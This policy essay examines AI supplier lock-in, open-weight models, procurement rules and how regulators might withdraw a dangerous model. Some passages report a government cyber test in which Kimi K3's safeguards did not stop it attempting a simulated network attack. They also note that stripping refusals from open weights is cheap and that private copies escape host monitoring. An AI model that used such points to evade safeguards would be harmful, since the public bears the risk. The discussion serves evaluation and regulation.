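A deployer that can choose among twenty hosts for an open model may still depend on one developer for the next version. Vercel reported that DeepSeek's models accounted for 22.6 percent of all tokens on its gateway in June 2026 and that open models together accounted for 29 percent, so DeepSeek supplied more than three quarters of the open-model use there. According to Nagle and Yue, most of the strongest open models released in 2025 came from Chinese companies.

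Much of the worry about these models concerns data, and people often confuse a model's developer with its host. If the benefits agency used DeepSeek's online service, claimants' records would go to a company that Chinese law can oblige to help the state, but they would not if the agency ran DeepSeek's model on its own servers. Taboga suggests that rules should distinguish these two cases, but notes that local copies still need independent checks for risks built into the weights, such as censorship.

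Governments have mostly restricted their own use of Chinese models. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. As of October 2026, the United States had relied on procurement bans and technical defences rather than a general ban, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). If the United States banned the models, American deployers that had switched to them to escape lock-in would have to pay to switch again.

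The supply of open-weight models is a less discussed problem. On 15 November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting advanced chips in third countries (BIS 2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes a serious threat to Chinese firms from this rule and from American developers' efforts to stop them from training on American models' output. State support might keep the Chinese firms going, but Artzi thinks outsiders probably cannot tell how financially independent they are (*Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*).

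If DeepSeek stopped publishing models, the agency's copy would keep processing claims. But nobody would be obliged to fix its faults, and it would gradually fall behind. The agency would therefore have much longer to switch to another model than Anthropic's customers had in June, when Fable 5 became unavailable within hours.

### What a developer can do before release

Moonshot offered a partial answer to the recall problem by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It launched the model as an online service on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

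On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, a version trained without the data cuts solved 90.5 percent of tasks and the released version solved 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. The released version could still do harm, since it solved far more tasks than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent. Moonshot kept the general coding data, and a model that is good at repairing software is usually fairly good at breaking it.

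The cuts seem to have done Moonshot little commercial harm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on a coding test, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. This kind of safeguard should also be harder to undo than trained refusals, because someone who wants the missing skill has to supply the training material and pay for the training, not just suppress a pattern in the weights.

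DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws. The cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro kept its score below that of this open model, which was already available. Without them, it would have scored higher. But criminals can download DeepSeek's model instead, so a voluntary safeguard protects the public only as far as the least careful developer allows. A binding rule would avoid this problem if it covered every major developer. In October, China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware or finds software flaws, but it is unclear whether they would cover a general coding model.

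Governments can also test a model between its launch as a service and the publication of its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. By 23 July, the British and American AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, had published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked the model to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it succeeded in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

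A week was long enough for the institutes to measure a danger they already knew to look for, but would not have been enough to find a leak triggered by only one claim form in a million. The institutes also could not have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing the model, regardless of what they found. The US government might struggle to stop even an American developer, because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment (Vagle, 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

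### What regulators can still demand

After release, the regulator's options depend on the demand.

| Demand | Effect of public weights | Who can still receive an order |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Training records stay private | Developer; hosts, about their own service |
| Testing | Outsiders need no permission | Hosts and deployers, for their own versions |
| Change | Repairs reach only those who install them | Hosts and deployers |
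| Restriction | Users can remove built-in limits | Hosts and deployers; chip suppliers, for large models |
| Withdrawal | Private copies keep working | Download sites, hosts and deployers |

Open weights change the need for disclosure least. A regulator cannot tell from the weights what data the developers used or which faults they found in their own tests, so the regulator still has to ask them. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires less disclosure from developers of open-source general-purpose models. They do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for the AI Office and for deployers, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

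The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the most powerful open models should not benefit. It also requires a licence that lets people freely use, change and share the model. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes Kimi K3's licence as restrictive, so that model might fail both conditions. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the definition of an open-source model remains ambiguous, which gives developers some room to claim the exemption while keeping control. The exemption does not extend to high-risk systems built on the model, so a European benefits agency would have the same duties whether it used an open or a closed model.

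The clearest gain from open weights is easier testing. A regulator can keep an exact copy of the model and examine it for years, whereas a closed provider can alter its model or refuse access. In Burnat and Davidson's model, better evidence leads a developer to reduce risks only if a penalty follows. Testing an open model from a developer beyond the regulator's reach may therefore warn deployers without making the developer more careful.

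Safety changes are harder to spread across open-weight models. Xu and colleagues report that by August 2026, people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A fault in an original model can persist in versions that their makers no longer maintain. The regulator can still order hosts to install a fix and deployers to repair or replace their own copies. But it may have no one to hold responsible for a version without safeguards. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the work uses more than a third of the original training computation, and removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

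Restrictions work well when they apply to an identifiable deployer. A regulator can forbid a benefits agency to use any model on claimants' medical records, regardless of who published the weights. A ban on models helping hackers is much harder to enforce. Companies that host a model can watch for such requests, but they can't see the requests a hacker makes to a private copy.

Hardware limits who can run the biggest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte each, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes and need at least eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Most people would have to rent that equipment, and a government could require cloud companies to check who was renting it. At the same precision, Qwen3-32B would need only about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card, so chip suppliers cannot do much to control who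 runs it.

Regulators cannot withdraw an open-weight model as quickly or completely as a closed one. Unlike the June order against Fable 5, an order against Kimi K3 would have left every downloaded copy working. Download sites can make a model harder to find, and Hugging Face removed one that was being marketed for cyberattacks, though Stokel-Walker found many others still there. Nvidia is the leading supplier of AI chips, so its purchase of Hugging Face gives American regulators one company to approach about both the chips and the site.

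One advantage of a slower withdrawal is that the regulator can set different deadlines for different users. When a closed provider switches off a model, every customer loses it at the same time. With open weights, the regulator could tell an advertising firm to stop using the leaking model tomorrow and give the benefits agency six months, with a filter on incoming forms in the meantime. The agency would still have to pay the $700,000, because an order against the model would rule out every host's copy.

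Open weights make it easier to test models, remove a careless host, or replace a failed company. But they also make it harder to repair every copy, and impossible to withdraw a dangerous ability from people who intend to misuse it. A regulator can mostly deal with a fault like the leak by working through hosts and deployers. To control a serious hacking ability, it would have to act before the developer publishes the weights, when it knows least about the model.

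## Measures that keep later regulation feasible

Regulators can make it easier to act later even if they don't yet know what will go wrong with a model. When the benefits agency signed its contract, nobody could have written a rule about oddly worded claim forms, but the agency could have insisted on the right to test the model and tried out a second provider. The table lists eight measures that governments or deployers can take before they know of any danger.

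| Measure | Obstacle it lowers | Who pays | Adopted for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | Weak bargaining power after adoption | Provider, and buyer through the price | Yes, for US civilian agencies |
| Portability duties | Switching costs | Mostly the provider | In US agency contracts |
| Independent audit rights | Provider's control of evidence | Auditor and provider | Partly, in the US and EU |
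| Incident reporting | Late discovery of faults | Provider | Yes, in the EU and California |
| Tested exit plans | Disruption when a service stops | Deployer | In some sectors, such as EU finance |
| Qualified second provider | Time needed to move | Deployer | Voluntarily |
| Critical-supplier designation | Lack of power over suppliers | Provider, then its customers | For cloud companies |
| Withdrawal order with notice | Sudden loss of service | Deployers and people exposed to the danger | The EU could do it but has not |

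### Terms agreed at the time of purchase

A buyer has the most bargaining power before it has built anything on the product. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to use that moment to protect themselves against lock-in. The memorandum covers contracts that agencies put out to tender or renew from the end of September 2025.

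Agencies' AI contracts must now include terms that limit the cost of changing vendor. For instance, a contract can require the vendor to pass on its knowledge, hand over data and models in a reusable form, and explain its prices. Where practicable, agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. This partly avoids the Collingridge dilemma, because an agency can name a harm without predicting its cause. The benefits agency could have decided to drop any model that disclosed one claimant's records to another, without knowing how that might happen.

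The policy still seems to be in force. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, cited M-25-22 when it announced a deal with OpenAI in September 2026.

But the memo does not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, so it would not have made Claude easier to remove from the Pentagon's classified networks. It also gives no regulator any power over a provider. If the benefits agency negotiates a right to leave, a hospital that uses the same model gains nothing. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate". (Jessica Tillipman is a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University.)

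Agencies also have trouble learning from one another's contracts. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says that federal use of AI reportedly more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. But according to the news site FedScoop, officials at GSA, which is supposed to run the shared library, and at three other agencies told the auditors that they were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require them to collect any.

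GSA has since tried to standardise the terms. In June it put out for comment a draft clause for contracts in which a language model handles government data (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that a vendor would have to give 30 days' notice before discontinuing or replacing a model, and let the agency try the successor in the meantime. If a change weakened the model's safeguards, the vendor would have seven days to report it. The government could suspend a system that performed badly. A vendor that did not correct a breach of the clause's rules on truthfulness and political neutrality could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system, up to a cap.

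Thirty days is not long. OpenAI gave users of GPT-4.5-preview three months, and Tursio's first migration took a couple.

The draft would also bar models from refusing work because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although vendors would not have to retrain a model to comply. A government can therefore use purchasing terms to remove a provider's safety limits as easily as to add new ones.

Companies objected to the draft for other reasons. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, refused to take responsibility for models it does not control and asked GSA to withdraw the whole proposal. Nvidia said that the publisher of an open-weight model may have no dealings with the government and so could not meet the terms, which would shut its models out of federal contracts.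 If Nvidia is right, a clause that requires portability would leave agencies with fewer models to switch to. GSA was still considering the clause in August.

### The one-dollar deals

While the budget office was warning agencies about lock-in, GSA was arranging nearly free chatbots for them. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* describes offers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for between $0.47 and $1 per agency. By May 2026, about 3.4 million people in government had access to AI tools through GSA's programme. Tillipman thought staff would come to depend on the tools out of habit, even where no technical barrier kept them from switching products, and that agencies' bargaining power "will not survive renewal".

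These offers look like the low opening prices that Farrell and Klemperer described. They also seem at odds with M-25-22, in which Vought suggested favouring vendors that avoid exclusive discounts and other incentives to concentrate spending. However, they made it cheaper than ever to use several providers at once, since an agency could have had all three chatbots for $2.47.

The Department of Health and Human Services gave its whole workforce access to Claude in December 2025. In March 2026 it told staff to look for alternatives, but on 19 October, with its discount about to expire, it announced plans to give Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the department as saying only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting and summarising. Tillipman called this an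 apparent admission of dependence and noted that the services sounded fairly general.

Another model could almost certainly summarise documents for the department. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of it, had begun moving its own chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year. The department more plausibly meant that it could not replace Claude by the end of the month without disrupting people's work. It plans to hold a competition for contracts with several suppliers, so the temporary award may be sensible until then. But if a regulator had wanted Claude withdrawn that October, the department would have been among the first to object.

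So far, the new prices are less alarming than Tillipman's warning suggested. OpenAI's deal gives agencies 50 percent off their usage for 27 months from October 2026, with no minimum spend. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) reports similar terms for Claude, at 40 percent off, though paying by use makes an agency's costs harder to predict. Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) reports that Google extended its $0.47 offer until the end of February 2027. Agencies will pay far more than a dollar once they pay by use, but because the discount applies to each unit of use, they can send some of their work elsewhere without penalty. In this respect, the discounts are much better than the spending commitments that tie customers to a cloud provider.

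### What a provider should hand over

Portability duties require the provider to do some of the work when a customer leaves. The EU's Data Act imposes them on cloud companies, and M-25-22 calls for agencies to get them by contract. They are a relatively light burden on the provider if they cover only what the customer brought or created, such as its prompts, records and tuning examples.

They achieve less when the valuable part belongs to the provider. M-25-22 mentions the portability of models as well as data, but GSA's draft clause would let vendors keep their model weights secret, so the benefits agency would still have to pay for its tuning again if it left a closed model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds that an application built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be expensive to "transplant", and no file format will fix that.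 A good set of tests is probably the most useful thing to carry over. Tursio's 110 questions helped cut its migration time from months to weeks, and it needed no provider's permission to write them.

A portability standard could freeze designs that are still immature. One written in early 2023 would have dealt mostly with prompts and answers and left out the stored memory and tool connections that agents now use. A standard that required every provider to store memory in the same way might have blocked better methods. Requiring providers to export the deployer's material in any open, documented format avoids most of this problem. The new provider then has to convert the material, but coding models can do much of that work.

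A more serious objection is that easy switching helps deployers leave careful providers as much as careless ones. It helped the Pentagon drop Anthropic, for example. Portability therefore works best alongside a minimum standard that binds every provider, and it is a poor substitute for safety regulation. In Burnat and Davidson's example, lower switching costs alone removed only about a quarter of the expected harm, while independent audit removed all of it.

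### Audit rights and incident reports

An audit is more informative when the provider cannot prepare for it. M-25-22 therefore directs agencies to run independent tests on data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles real use as closely as possible. Vendors must give agencies enough access and time for these tests. GSA's draft clause would likewise let the government run automated tests of safety and bias without revealing the questions.

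Even a secret test can become a formality. The memo allows agencies to leave testing to vendors when that is "most appropriate", as long as the agency monitors it closely, and an agency short of engineers may often choose this option. Ordinary test data would probably also miss the leak. If one claim form in a million triggers it, a test on 10,000 random forms has about a 1 percent chance of finding it. Testers have to try to break the model, and it helps to pay them more when they succeed.

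Test results may not reach other users of the model either. Under M-25-22, a contract must not stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but this does not require the agency to warn a bank that uses the same model. In an article on the Pentagon's AI contracts, Tillipman (2026) argues that the government's failure to secure proper transparency and audit rights matters more than the question that dominated the public debate. By her account, OpenAI's control over its own cloud service and safety systems might restrict the military more than the written limits Anthropic had asked for. A customer without audit rights would have trouble finding out whether a provider's systems restrict it in this way.

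Incident reporting spreads knowledge that audits miss. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a California law passed in 2025 generally gives developers of such models 15 days to report critical ones. GSA's draft clause sets a 72-hour deadline, according to PubKGroup. Reporting costs little compared with keeping a second provider, and it shortens the time that deployers unknowingly use a faulty model.

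Incident reporting fails when providers can argue about what counts as an incident, as they can with accidents during testing. A report may also reach the regulator without reaching the people who need it. Hopkins and colleagues note that AI products often pass through several firms, with little record of who depends on whom. A benefits agency, for example, may have bought its claims software from a contractor and not know which model it uses. The regulator therefore needs a list of deployers as well as a report of the fault.

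### Plans for leaving and a second provider

M-25-22 requires agencies to work out the transfer of data as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. That is reasonable for an orderly ending, but a withdrawal order could come before the agency has made any such decision. European banks have to prepare earlier, with tested exit plans for their important suppliers. The benefits agency could do something similar by running a few hundred old claims through another model every three months and comparing the decisions. This takes staff time, and the deployer will be tempted to write a plan and skip the test.

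Exit plans can also fail together. If 500 organisations all name the same alternative, each plan may look sound by itself, but the alternative may not have enough chips to serve them all in the same week. Voluntary demand alone left Moonshot short of capacity when it launched Kimi K3. Somebody therefore has to collect the plans and add up the demand.

A second provider counts as qualified if it has already passed the deployer's tests and security checks and has agreed to take the full workload at short notice. Having one removes most of the wait when a deployer switches providers. After losing Claude, the Pentagon decided to use several models, but M-25-22 does not require agencies to have more than one.

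The usual objection is cost. For the benefits agency it was $60,000 a year, and smaller deployers may find even that too much. Using several suppliers also adds work. When GAO asked 24 federal agencies about buying cloud services, 11 reported technical difficulties such as getting different vendors' systems to work together, and 15 had trouble finding services authorised for government use. A shared platform can spread both the cost and the work. The US government has one, called USAi, but agencies have had to pay for it since September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*). Requiring a second provider would make little sense for a chatbot that drafts press releases, but the case is much stronger for a system that pays people's rent.

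A reserve model does not help if it has the same fault as the main model. Attacks that work on one model often work on others, so an agency should test any attack that succeeds against its main model on the reserve model too.

### Designating critical AI suppliers

Regulators who supervise an important supplier directly do not have to wait for its customers to complain. The EU's financial supervisors and Britain's Treasury can already designate suppliers that are critical to finance, but the 19 companies that the EU named in November 2025 did not include a specialist AI developer. (Hegseth's designation of Anthropic was almost the opposite, because he used it to remove a supplier and not to supervise one.)

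A government that extended this idea to AI would have to decide which providers are critical. A good measure would be how long a provider's essential customers would need to replace it, which supervisors could learn from exit tests. Counting users would be simpler but would often pick the wrong companies, because a chatbot with 50 million casual users is easier to do without than a small provider whose model handles benefits claims for half the country.

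The provider has to pay fees and commit staff time to supervision, and it passes some of the expense on to customers. Designation can also make customers more willing to depend on the provider, because they may take it as a sign that the government will never let the provider fail. Supervisors will probably need their own technical staff, since without them they could not check what a designated provider says about its own systems.

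### How much notice to give

An immediate withdrawal order protects the public soonest, but it cuts deployers off before they can switch to another model. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 deployers use a dangerous model. Sixty need half a month to switch, thirty need two months, and ten need seven, about as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude. Each month a deployer goes without a model counts as 1 unit of harm, and each month the dangerous model stays in use counts as 20, for the risk to the public. These figures leave out the cost of switching, which every deployer pays whatever the notice period.

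With an immediate order, the sixty lose half a month of service each, the thirty lose two months and the ten lose seven, for a total of 30 + 60 + 70 = 160 months. With two months' notice, only the slowest ten lose service, for five months each, a total of 50 months. The two months of risk count as another 40, which brings the total to 90.

| Notice | Disruption | Risk | Total | Total if the slowest ten need three months |
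|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 0 | 160 | 120 |
| Half a month | 110 | 10 | 120 | 80 |
| Two months | 50 | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Seven months | 0 | 140 | 140 | 140 |

Another month of notice is worth giving as long as the number of deployers still unable to move is greater than the monthly risk. After two months, ten deployers are still stuck, so a third month would save 10 units but add 20 units of risk. A higher risk shortens the best notice period. If the risk were 50 units a month, half a month would be best, with a total of 135 units compared with 150 for two months. The regulator should give no notice if the risk is above 100 units a month, and should wait until every deployer can move if it is below 10.

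The regulator will not know the risk exactly, but it may not need to. If it estimated the risk at 20 and gave two months' notice, but the true figure was 50, the mistake would add 15 units to the total cost. A temporary safeguard can help more than a better estimate. For example, a filter on incoming forms that halved the risk from 20 to 10 would cut the total cost of a two-month order from 90 to 70.

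The deployers and the public want different notice periods. A seven-month period causes no loss to the deployers but a loss of 140 units to the public, so a regulator who listens only to deployers will choose it. No regulator seems to have adopted a standard notice period for AI models. In 2026 the Pentagon gave itself 180 days, while Anthropic's customers had almost no warning before Fable 5 became unavailable.

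The example assumes that the risk stays the same until the last deployer has left. That is roughly right for a model that helps hackers, since they may need only one remaining account, but the risk from a leak falls as deployers leave. If each of the 100 deployers accounted for 0.2 units a month, the regulator could give each one as long as it needed to leave, and the total cost would be only 32. The provider would have to switch off customers one at a time, as Anthropic in effect did when it restored Mythos 5 only to approved organisations. Deployers would have a reason to exaggerate how long they needed, but the regulator could check their claims against earlier exit tests.

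Speeding up the slowest deployers is worth more than speeding up everyone else. If the ten slowest could move in three months instead of seven, the two-month order would cost 50 instead of 90. Speeding up the other ninety would not reduce that cost, because they already leave in time.

Deployers will prepare to move only if they believe the regulator will enforce the deadline instead of waiting for the slowest. Under a firm two-month rule, a slow deployer that cut its moving time from seven months to three would avoid four months without service. If each month of service was worth $1 million to it and there was a 5 percent chance of an order in any year, the preparation would be worth $200,000 a year, more than three times what a second provider costs the benefits agency. But the benefits agency would find the threat of losing service hard to believe, since no minister will stop half a million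 payments to punish it for being slow. For services like that, the government has to require the exit tests and the second provider directly.
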